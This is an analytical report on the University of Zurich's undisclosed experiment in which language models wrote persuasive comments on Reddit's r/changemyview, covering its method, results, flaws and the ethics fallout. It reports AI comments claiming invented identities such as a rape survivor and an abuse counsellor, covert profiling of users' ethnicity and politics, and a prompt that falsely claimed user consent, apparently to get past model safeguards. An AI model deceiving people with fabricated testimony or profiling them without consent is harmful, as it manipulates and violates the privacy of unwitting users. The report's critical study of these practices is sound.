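# The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

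## How the experiment worked and what the AI comments said

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team at the University of Zurich used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write comments for r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. The team wanted to find out whether AI could change people's views in ordinary online arguments. It told nobody on the forum about the experiment, and some of the comments included an invented life story. The forum's users, its volunteer moderators and Reddit learned of the study only after it had ended. The team wrote to the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the users in late April. A formal complaint and a threat of legal action followed, and the team gave up its plan to publish. The only public results are in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract that the team had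 shared with the moderators as a draft. It reports that the AI comments succeeded at three to six times the human rate.

### The forum

Reddit is made up of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators who write and enforce its rules. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded r/changemyview in 2013 after noticing that all his friends held similar opinions. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho's report for The Washington Post, put the subreddit's membership at 3.8 million and quoted its description of itself as a "place to post an opinion you accept may be flawed". The user who starts a discussion, called the original poster, states a view and the reasons for it, then has three hours to begin replying to people who dispute it.

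Under the rules, a top-level comment, which replies directly to the original post, must challenge or question at least one part of the stated view. Replies further down may agree with it. If a comment leads the original poster to reconsider, even in part, the poster awards it a delta (∆), and the forum shows each user's delta count beside their username. The draft gives the example of a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter replied that paying a physics teacher more than an equally qualified English teacher breeds resentment, and that pupils would soon work out which subjects the school values. The poster thanked the commenter for raising factors they had ignored, and awarded a delta.

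The forum is convenient for studying persuasion because people volunteer an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly record whether they changed their minds. Researchers had analysed its conversations for years, but the Zurich team intervened in them because earlier experiments on AI persuasion had mostly relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. The team knew that the forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. In a note to the moderators, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), it apologised for breaking the rule and explained that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

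### From a new post to an AI comment

The draft describes a six-step pipeline in which LLMs did most of the work. In the first step, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet screen new posts with the help of a web search and exclude any that required knowledge from after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model in use ended. The sample should therefore contain relatively few arguments about current news.

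In the second step, the team randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also received a profile of the original poster. The community-aligned condition used a model that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms. The team grouped posts by topic and a standard readability score and randomized within each group, which made it less likely that one condition would get, for example, most of the posts about politics.

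The third step, profiling, applied only to the personalized condition. An LLM inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.

In the fourth step, the models wrote sixteen candidate replies to every post, whatever its condition. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all 2024 models, shared the work in the generic and personalized conditions. A version of GPT-4o with the extra training on delta-winning comments wrote all the community-aligned replies. Another LLM then judged the sixteen candidates in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted. Few people who argue on Reddit write that many versions of a comment before posting one. The draft does not give the judge's criteria.

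Finally, a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, drawn from a bell curve centred on 15 minutes. A two-hundred-word reply within seconds of the post would presumably have given the accounts away. A researcher read every comment to make sure it contained nothing harmful or unethical. According to the note that Retraction Watch printed, the team's members wrote none of the comments themselves.

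### The instructions to the models

Two of the team's prompts, the instructions given to a model, have become public at least in part. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted from a document of prompts that the team planned to use for writing the comments. The model could use any persuasive strategy except "deception and lying about facts and real events", but it could "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". It was told to adapt its approach to the tone of the other person's opinion, and its strategies could include logic, evidence, appeals to emotion, personal stories and rapport.

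The prompt forbade lying about facts but allowed invented personas. This distinction is hard to maintain on a forum where people argue from their own lives, because personal experience there serves as evidence on questions of fact, and inventing it is the most natural way to lie about them. In an example Willison gives, one account claimed to be a political centrist married to a Hispanic woman whose parents had emigrated from El Salvador. The comment said that neither side of her family had ever voted Republican, yet all but two aunts were strict on immigration control. The model had made up the wife and her relatives, but a reader who believed the comment would have revised an opinion on a factual matter, how immigrant families see immigration.

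404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* gives the text of the other prompt, which was used for profiling. The team told the model to act as an "expert investigator" and choose an age band, a gender, an ethnicity and a political leaning (progressive, conservative or centrist), and name a city or country, with "unknown" as an option for each. The prompt lists the clues to look for, including mentions of college or retirement, gendered language, regional slang, local sports teams and hints of a time zone.

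The team also told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. In fact, no user had consented or even knew about the experiment. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, explains the sentence as a way around the models' safety restrictions. That is the obvious reading, although the draft does not mention the sentence.

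The researchers later defended the profiling by saying that the personalization used only broad demographic attributes and that a two-step process protected users' privacy. However, The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the preregistration, the plan the team had filed beforehand, instructed the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. The two accounts are consistent if "personal information" meant only the five inferred attributes. Even then, most people who ask for counterarguments don't expect anyone to guess their ethnicity and politics from a hundred of their old comments.

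### The personas

A persona was an identity for the supposed commenter, so a model could invent one even without a profile of the original poster. The Decoder suggests that the personas were part of the personalized condition, but nobody outside the team can check this because the comments that later became public are not labeled by condition.

The moderators' announcement listed accounts that had posed as a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the damage done by setting men against women. The Decoder lists others that posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid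 surrogacy. In a February 2025 discussion of sexual violence against men, an account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, now decades older, and used that history to argue that women suffer such violence more often and with worse effects. The comment runs to several paragraphs and has the hesitations and half-jokes of someone talking about a painful memory.

A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the team saw and approved these personas. The team also approved a comment that, according to The Decoder, argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. r/changemyview asks for arguments against whatever the original poster believes, which sometimes calls for an ugly one, but the draft gives no criteria for what the reviewer would have counted as harmful. It also never mentions that the accounts claimed false identities.

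### What the released comments contain

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), by two communication researchers in Singapore, analysed these comments to show how common the personas were. In 657 of them (42.9%), the supposed author claimed a first-person identity based on a demographic group, a profession, or an experience such as immigration or military service. In 64.7%, the comment invoked first-hand experience as a reason to believe it. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials.

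The personas were routine, and most were probably much duller than the ones that made the news. In one of the paper's examples, a comment about democracy begins with "I work in tech" and then says the commenter has met construction workers who explain social issues better than political analysts do. Every such personal claim was false, since a language model has no job and has met nobody.

The percentages should be treated with some caution because a language model also assigned the labels. Jaidka and Ahmed had Llama 3.3 70B read each comment separately and mark the passages that fitted their definitions. For the identity labels, they checked 50 comments the model had marked and 50 it had not, and found no systematic errors. For the authority labels, which include the 64.7% figure, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on similar material. They did a full comparison with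 two human readers only for the labels for cognitive biases, such as treating one vivid case as proof that something is common. The model agreed with the readers about 95% of the time, but this is an upper bound because the researchers had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of the comments targeted the other person's identity, but this figure deserves less weight than the paper gives it and is weak evidence of profiling. The passages they print as examples include "Teenagers", "American tourists" and "Abrahamic faiths", in comments about those groups rather than about the other person. A label that covers any mention of a social group will apply often in political argument, whoever is writing. The same problem affects the 67.2% figure for comments with any identity content, but not the 42.9% figure for first-person claims.

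Jaidka and Ahmed think the AI comments differed strongly from what people write on the forum. Nearly all the AI comments appealed to authority, and three quarters cited an outside source such as a law or a study, while most human counterarguments make no appeal to authority. But the human data come from earlier collections of r/changemyview comments, not from replies in the same threads, so differences in topic and period could account for part of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done. They also give no human figure for first-person identity claims. People on the forum argue from their own lives too, and it is unknown how much more often the AI accounts did so.

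Jaidka and Ahmed treat the archive as a record of LLMs working "under minimal normative constraints" because at least some of them had instructions to disregard ethics. The published prompts support a weaker description. The instruction not to worry about ethics appears in the profiling prompt, and the prompt for writing comments, as excerpted by Willison, prohibited lying about facts.

### Posts, comments and accounts

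Reports of the experiment give different totals, largely because they count different things. The draft, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running, gives 1,061 as the number of posts on which the accounts had commented. Later totals are for comments, with about 1,700 in Ho's report and 1,783 in The Decoder's. The archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads.

That is almost exactly one comment per thread, so repeated comments on the same posts cannot explain why the archive covers about 450 more discussions than the draft. The draft's early date may explain the difference, though the team already gave March 2025 as the end of the period. About 250 comments included in the highest total are missing from the archive, plausibly because they were deleted before the release. The archive may also be slightly too broad, since Jaidka and Ahmed count five subreddits in their summary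 of it, but the study was supposed to involve only one. No published source reconciles all these numbers.

The team told users that it had started with 34 accounts, as Ho reports, and that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, so they could still see the forum but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 carried on, posting 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined total, because 15 a day over four months comes to about 1,800, whereas 13 accounts each posting at that rate would have left more than 15,000. The team called the volume negligible compared with the forum's 7,000 posts a day, but about 1,500 original posters had an AI comment in their thread.

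The archive covers 33 accounts, far more than the 13 that Reddit had not hidden, so it must include comments from hidden accounts, and some of its 1,532 comments may never have been read. The draft claims that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. That may be true, but the draft omits that Reddit's filters had caught most of the accounts within two weeks, either because of the text or because of how new accounts behave.

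The team calculated its persuasion rates from 478 of the 1,061 posts because it discarded the 583 that later disappeared from the forum.

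## What the persuasion results show

On the remaining 478 posts, the AI comments received deltas much more often than human comments usually do. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports the delta rate, the share of comments that received a delta, for each condition and for human commenters. It also ranks each condition against individual forum users.

| | Delta rate | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
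|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human commenters | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The claim that the AI comments succeeded at three to six times the human rate comes from dividing the lowest and highest AI rates, 0.09 and 0.18, by the human rate of 0.03. The draft's chart gives the human rate as 0.027, which makes the range 3.3 to 6.7 times.

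To calculate the percentiles, the team took every user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and worked out what share of each user's comments had earned a delta. It then counted how many users had a lower rate than the AI's average in each condition. The experts were users in this group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Beating the typical user is not very hard, because at a rate of 2.7%, someone who posts 30 comments should expect less than one delta, and about four in ten such people would get none. The experts are a more demanding comparison, and two of the three conditions still ranked above nearly all of them. The team reports that changing the 30-comment and 30-delta thresholds made little difference.

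The team concluded that LLMs surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" and that the LLMs' ranking was approaching thresholds experts associate with existential risk from AI. Both conclusions are far too strong, because the ranking only compares users of one forum by how often they win deltas.

### Whether profiling helped

The draft does not give the number of posts in each condition. Assuming the 478 posts were split evenly among the three conditions, each had about 159. A rate of 0.18 would then be about 29 deltas, 0.17 about 27, and 0.09 about 14.

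The team calculated its intervals with the Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. For a proportion p of n observations, the interval is centred at (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) and extends on each side by z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 29 deltas in 159 posts, the centre is 0.19 and the interval extends 0.06 on each side, from 0.13 to 0.25. The draft reports the same interval, so the even split must be approximately correct.

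On these numbers, the personalized replies, which were written with a profile of the poster, won about two more deltas than the generic replies. The difference in rates is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 points in favour of the generic replies to nearly 10 points in favour of the personalized ones. The team would have needed more than 15,000 posts in each condition to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points.

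Personalized AI had the highest raw persuasion figures, and The Decoder reported that it "showed the highest persuasive power", but the experiment doesn't show that personalization made the AI more persuasive. To test for that effect, the team inferred the ethnicity and politics of every poster in the personalized condition. The effect may still exist, since the draft cites earlier work in which personalization did make LLMs more persuasive.

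The community-aligned replies did noticeably worse than the others, although the team had trained their model on comments that had won deltas. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but it becomes borderline after correcting for comparisons among three conditions. Its cause is also unclear, because the community-aligned condition did not use Claude or Llama. The extra training may have made the replies worse, or the other models may have been better at winning deltas. The CMV Mod Team (2025) objected in *META*, its announcement of the experiment to the forum, that the use of several models made the findings questionable. This objection is fair for the community-aligned result but weaker for the comparison of personalized with generic replies, since the same three models wrote both.

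### The comparison with human commenters

The team randomly assigned posts to the three conditions, but it could not assign human commenters to posts, because people choose what to answer and when. They may pick subjects they know well, which would raise their delta rate, but they also write one-line comments and join discussions after the original poster has left. The AI accounts wrote a substantial comment every time. Jaidka and Ahmed report a median length of 226 words in the released archive.

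The human rate of 3% is the share of comments that won a delta, not the share of posters who changed their minds. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, uses r/changemyview discussions from 2013 to 2015 that average 50 comments each, including replies to other comments. If every poster in those discussions gave one delta, only 2% of comments would win one. The AI comments faced the same competition, so this alone does not bias the comparison. But an early AI comment may have won a delta that a person making the same argument would have won an hour later. The team could have tested for this by leaving a random group of posts without an AI comment and checking whether fewer of those posters awarded any delta. The draft has no such group, so it cannot show how many additional people changed their minds because of the AI.

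One scoring rule in the draft favours the human baseline. The baseline includes only top-level comments, but a comment counts as successful if the poster awards a delta anywhere in the exchange that follows. In the draft's discussion of teachers' pay, the poster rejected a top-level argument against applying supply and demand to public goods, then gave a delta to a later reply in the same exchange, so the top-level comment counts as successful. People can use the back-and-forth to refine their case, whereas the archive suggests that the AI accounts rarely commented twice in a thread.

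The missing posts are a more serious problem. The 583 that the team discarded were 55% of the total, and posts probably don't disappear at random. For example, a poster who loses interest may delete the discussion, while one who stays to argue has more chances to award a delta. The remaining posters may therefore have been unusually persuadable. That would matter less if the human baseline also excluded deleted posts, but the team does not say whether it did.

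The AI comments in the three conditions won about 70 deltas in total on the 478 posts. At worst, they won none on the other 583, which would make their rate over all 1,061 posts 6.6%, about 2.4 times the human baseline. So deleted posts could account for much of the reported advantage, but not all of it.

The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, about half the draft's overall rate of 15%. The rates differ because the draft counts only comments on posts that survived, while the 1,783 appear to be all the comments the accounts made, including those on deleted posts and those that Reddit hid from other users. The figures are compatible. If 45% of the 1,783 comments were on surviving posts and won deltas at the draft's rate, they would account for about 117 of the 137 deltas. The 7.7% figure is probably too low for comments that people could see.

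Each AI comment was also the best of sixteen candidates and usually appeared early, when the poster was likely to still be there. The team reports that its results held after controlling for the time between post and comment, and that they were consistent across topics and levels of readability. Controlling for time is the right check, but the draft gives neither the method nor the figures, so readers can't verify the result. Choosing from sixteen candidates is less of a flaw, because anyone running a propaganda campaign could easily do the same. It makes sense to test the whole system, but the result doesn't compare one attempt by a model with one attempt by a person.

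Some of the AI's success may also have come from its invented identities, which let it give false testimony that an honest commenter could not have offered. The draft does not separate comments that used a persona from those that did not, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text of the comments, not which ones won deltas.

Alpert and Adams, writing in Pursuit, argue that the team failed to control for bots, trolls and deleted posts, and that the AI may have been persuading other AI. The team did account for deleted posts by excluding them, although this caused the problem described above. Alpert and Adams are right that the draft contains no check that the original posters were human. But any bots among the posters would also have judged human comments. They would have inflated the AI's advantage only if they preferred AI-written arguments, and Alpert and Adams give no evidence of such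 a preference.

### What a delta measures

A delta is a public acknowledgement of a changed view, but the change can be small. In the discussion of teachers' pay, the delta that followed the longer exchange went to a suggestion that schools should pay all teachers more. The poster could accept that without giving up the original idea of paying some teachers extra. The study would count this delta the same as one given for a complete reversal.

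*Change My View?* (2026), a study of how to forecast deltas, treats them as a conservative measure of persuasion because only the poster awards them and smaller shifts in belief probably go unmarked. Deltas also miss readers who change their minds without commenting. They could overstate persuasion too, since awarding one takes little effort and is a courteous way to end an argument on a forum devoted to changing minds. These problems affect human and AI comments alike, so they distort the absolute rates more than the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate.

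A delta records what a poster was willing to write during the discussion. The team did not ask posters about their views again, so the study has no evidence on whether they still believed what they wrote a week later.

### Whether anyone noticed

In the draft, the researchers took users' apparent silence about AI as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities. But the forum's rules discourage users from publicly voicing suspicions that an account is AI. In its announcement, the CMV Mod Team had to explain that Rule 3 would not prevent anyone from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Users who suspect a violation can report it to the moderators instead, and the researchers would not have seen those reports.

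At least one user suspected something. Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator shortly before the team disclosed the experiment, told the podcast Community Signal about identifying one of the accounts as a bot while still an ordinary user. MacGregor first thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, then found that its comments made no sense as propaganda, and never reported it. This is one person's recollection, given after the disclosure, and it doesn't contradict the draft's narrow claim about what users said, but it shows why users' silence is poor evidence that nobody noticed.

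Reddit's filters did not reveal the experiment to the company, but the experiment lost about 60% of its accounts within two weeks, so its network did not blend in seamlessly. The survival of the other accounts supports the draft's recommendation that platforms improve their detection. A spokesperson later said that Reddit had refined its automated tools in response, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

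### Evidence from recruited participants

There is now much better evidence that AI can out-persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Unlike the Zurich team, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to human or AI persuaders.

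Ordinary recruits moved participants 4.7 points further towards the proposal than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than the recruits did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done paid research and competed for cash prizes.

These results make the direction of the Zurich finding quite believable, but they show a smaller advantage for AI. The AI had about 2.7 times the effect of ordinary recruits and 1.6 times that of elite debaters. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Points on a scale and deltas aren't interchangeable, so the ratios allow only a rough comparison. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues used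 several models newer than the Zurich team's, and their AI did not reach six times the human effect. A plausible reason is that the people in their study were paid to persuade, while the Reddit baseline includes whatever people happened to post.

Hackenburg and colleagues also offer an explanation for the AI's persuasiveness, which the Zurich study could not. Their AI wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion was also greater in conditions with more checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted it better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Speed within a conversation cannot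 have been the advantage on Reddit, where people could take as long as they liked to reply. But an account that answers many posts with a couple of hundred words of argument each may benefit from the same preference for quantity.

This explanation does not establish how much the invented life stories helped. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But these results come from people in short live chats and may not apply to an AI account claiming to be a survivor of abuse.

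Hackenburg and colleagues cannot resolve the Zurich team's doubt about whether paid participants behave like people who argue by choice. Posters on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments, which makes their situation somewhat like a persuasion experiment. Ordinary chatbot use offers fewer opportunities to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

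The Reddit study had no follow-up, but Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

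## The complaint and the responses of the university and Reddit

The team messaged the moderators on Reddit in March 2025, after it had finished posting, to disclose the experiment. The message linked to the draft and listed the team's accounts, including those Reddit had already removed. The team called the message "part of a disclosure step" in a study that the university's Institutional Review Board had approved under the number 24.04.01.

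The team wanted to tell the forum's users that it had studied them and why. In The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), a moderator who goes by LucidLeviathan recalled that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the hostile reaction. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish. The researchers refused, although their first message had already apologised for breaking the forum's rule on AI text. The moderators also filed an ethics complaint with the university and delayed telling users to give it time to answer.

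These exchanges took more than a month. On Saturday 26 April, the CMV Mod Team told the forum about the experiment, the complaint and the university's answer, and listed the 13 accounts that were still active. The moderators withheld the researchers' names at the researchers' request and warned that they would remove comments that guessed at the names.

On Monday 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote in the same thread that the company was preparing legal demands. The university still stood by its approval of the study that day, according to Retraction Watch. By 29 April, it was telling journalists that the team had not followed advice from the university's ethics committee, and it announced that the researchers would not publish. By 30 April, the public link to the draft no longer worked.

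The team had collected its data before anyone could object, so the objections from moderators, users and Reddit stopped only the paper. Jaidka and Ahmed write incorrectly that these objections halted the experiment.

### What the committee approved

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the project in April 2024, about seven months before the first AI comments. Americans call a body that reviews research on people an "Institutional Review Board". The application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". Only the Reddit study involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

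According to a university statement printed in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. By contrast, Ho reported that the team told the forum's users that the committee had "reviewed and approved" the study's approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical.

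Both accounts could be true, because the committee can do more than approve or reject a project. Its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow positive, negative and conditionally positive opinions, the last when changes could remove a project's ethical problems. The university's statements do not identify which kind the Reddit study received. An approval number together with a list of improvements looks most like a conditional opinion. If so, the approval depended on conditions that the team did not meet. But the university called the three points recommendations, and the committee can also attach recommendations to an unconditional approval.

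A team convinced that any warning would ruin the experiment could take the advice to inform participants "as much as possible" to mean that nobody had to be told until the end, especially if the committee had agreed that prior consent was impractical. The advice on platform rules cannot be read so loosely. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so to follow that advice the team would have had to label the comments, get an exemption from the moderators or run the experiment elsewhere. The moderators later wrote that they would have declined a request.

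The Atlantic gives a different date for the review. It cites a university spokesperson as saying that the committee received notice of the study "last month", which would be after the experiment had ended. The correct date is probably April 2024, since according to the same article the committee advised the researchers before they began posting.

### Why the advice was not binding

The university told journalists that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects. This fits the rules of procedure, under which the committee reviews projects and gives an opinion but cannot stop a study or punish anyone. Since that opinion can be negative, The Atlantic's report that the committee cannot reject studies is slightly too strong.

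Swiss law sets a stricter procedure for research covered by the Human Research Act, in force since 2014. The Act covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, and it requires researchers to apply to a cantonal ethics committee, which is separate from the faculty's. According to the University of Zurich faculty committee's guidance for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the aim of the research decides whether the Act applies, whatever methods the researchers use, and studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside it.

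The Reddit experiment was about opinions, not health, so the Act almost certainly did not apply. The guidance dates from September 2025, after the experiment, but the definition it interprets was already in force. It also says that the Act's exact scope remains unclear and advises researchers in doubtful cases to ask the cantonal committee whether it has jurisdiction. There is no public sign that anyone asked in this case.

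Data protection law applies whether or not a study concerns health. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for Zurich, told Swissinfo that media reports pointed to possible violations, particularly in the profiling of users. Her office had not opened a formal investigation because it first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers had run the study.

The university's position was that the researchers had run the study as individuals and were responsible for it. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and that no university researchers or students took part while it was running. This is hard to reconcile with some of the university's other statements. It had declined to tell 404 Media the name of "the department where the research took place", and it had confirmed a formal warning to the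 principal investigator, the person in charge of the study. The university has not publicly explained what that warning means if, as it says, none of its staff was running the project.

### The alleged gaps in the review

The moderators' complaint alleged that the review had serious gaps, and their announcement describes two. The first was a provision for group applications, which the researchers had told them let a team apply before it had fully defined each study. The moderators thought this created a high risk of abuse and that the Reddit experiment had proved it.

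The rules of procedure do allow a group application to cover several related studies, and applicants must describe procedures and materials only in as much detail as they have at the time. When something changes later, the researchers themselves go back through a checklist. If they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question where they previously did, they should apply for an amendment.

Such a system is practical because a project lasting several years will change as results come in, and a committee that meets about every two months cannot review every new questionnaire. It works less well when the studies in a group carry very different risks. The Reddit study shared an application with three studies that used no bots, and the committee had singled out the Reddit study as unusually difficult. The committee could have asked for a separate application once the design was settled, but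 the university's statements don't mention such a request.

The second gap the moderators alleged was a switch from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments", which the researchers made without consulting the committee first. The latter phrase describes two of the experiment's three conditions, the personalized and the community-aligned replies.

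Whether the switch required an amendment depends on the answers the team gave on the checklist in 2024, which are not public. If the team had declared that it would collect personal information without consent, the profiling might not have changed any answer from "no" to "yes". If it had declared only that AI would argue from people's stated values, inferring their ethnicity and politics from old posts seems like the sort of change an amendment is meant to cover. The community-aligned replies are a less obvious case because they required no information about the recipient.

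The team's closest reply in press reports was that the committee had reviewed and approved its approach, which doesn't address the timing of the change. The university promised to "critically review the relevant assessment processes" but did not publicly confirm or deny either allegation. The account of the switch therefore rests on the moderators, who had corresponded with both sides.

### What the complaint obtained

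The chair of the ethics committee answered the complaint before the moderators went public. The table lists the moderators' six requests alongside that answer and the university's later statements.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Advise against publication and take any available steps to prevent it | Refused |
| Review how the study gained approval and whether oversight was adequate | Reported a careful investigation, then promised another |
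| State the university's position publicly and apologise to users | Statements to journalists, with no apology in them |
| Commit to stronger oversight of AI experiments on people | Promised stricter review |
| Require moderators' explicit permission for studies that interact with users | Promised to coordinate with communities beforehand |
| Provide any other appropriate relief | Formal warning to the principal investigator |

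The chair wrote that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication. The university also argued that preventing it would be wrong, because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were minimal. The lack of authority would have been enough to turn down a request to block publication, but the moderators had also asked the university to advise against it, which needs no legal authority. By also defending publication, the university sided with the researchers on the merits, and the moderators strongly rejected its reasoning.

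The same committee had called the study exceptionally challenging a year earlier. A study can be ethically difficult to justify and still do little harm, but the chair's answer, as the moderators summarised it, contained no evidence about harm beyond the researchers' own view that the bot "did little harm".

The warning was the only sanction that became public. The committee has no power under its rules to issue warnings, so this one presumably came from elsewhere in the university. Neither the moderators' summary nor the university's press statements say who issued it or which rule the investigator had broken.

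The promise to coordinate with communities is weaker than the moderators' request, because coordination could mean asking for permission, but it could also mean giving notice or hearing objections and going ahead. A digest of the Swiss press by the University of Lausanne reports that the University of Zurich also promised "firmer recommendations", which would still not be binding, and closer attention to the rules of online communities.

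The committee's later documents show little sign of these promises. The September 2025 guidance, issued five months after the moderators' post, does not mention moderators, platform rules or online communities. It keeps group applications, which can cover studies not yet planned in detail and run for up to four years. It does require researchers who use deception to explain it to participants immediately after data collection, and those who collect data covertly to get written consent afterwards for its use. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a self-assessment form, still lets researchers decide whether their study needs an application. The committee may be reviewing online experiments more strictly without having put this in its guidance.

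The chair told the moderators that a careful investigation had already taken place, but days later the university told the press that its authorities "will now investigate" the incidents in detail. The university does not appear to have published the findings of either investigation.

### The decision not to publish

The university said that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. This is accurate in that the university had declined to block publication, but the researchers were under heavy pressure from others. Lee had announced Reddit's legal demands the day before the decision was reported, and users and other researchers were condemning the study. A member of the team wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the university who studies AI disinformation, that they were receiving "dozens of death threats". Spitale, who opposes experimenting on Reddit users without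 their knowledge, shared the message with The Atlantic.

The team had first defended itself in the moderators' thread, telling users that every decision had followed principles of ethical conduct, user safety and transparency. It also reviewed the comments the moderators had flagged and found nothing harmful or deceptive in them "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself", according to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. That is a large exception, since impersonation was the moderators' main complaint about several of those comments.

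According to Research Live, the team later went further and offered users its "full and deeply felt apology", saying that it had acted in good faith and had not intended to cause distress. The team wrote that the community's disappointment and frustration "made us regret the discomfort that the study may have caused". It added that it would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the dataset. Press reports quote the apology without giving its exact date.

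In its March message, the team had insisted that the study was crucial. It addressed the new apology to the users themselves and backed it by giving up the data. In the published extracts, though, the team regrets how people felt about the study and does not say that it should have asked them first.

### Reddit's legal demands

Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that it violated academic research and human rights norms, and that Reddit's user agreement, its site-wide rules and the forum's rules prohibited it. In the extracts the press quoted, he does not name particular clauses.

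The moderators classed every AI comment as a violation of the forum's Rule 5, and noted that Reddit requires users to follow each forum's rules as well as its own. A moderator, DuhChappers, also told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's ban on impersonating "an individual or an entity" in a misleading or deceptive way. This violation is less clear than the undisclosed AI text, because the team could have replied that its accounts impersonated no actual individual, since the rape survivor and the trauma counsellor were invented. DuhChappers thought this would be a stretch when the bots claimed outright to be people they were not.

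Reddit banned all the accounts linked to the experiment and removed their comments. It had hidden most of the accounts long before anyone complained, although an article in Pursuit asks why the company waited for the moderators to complain if it could already detect the accounts. The remaining 13 were still up on 26 April, partly because the moderators had not asked Reddit to remove them. The moderators had locked the comments and left them visible so that users could read them in context.

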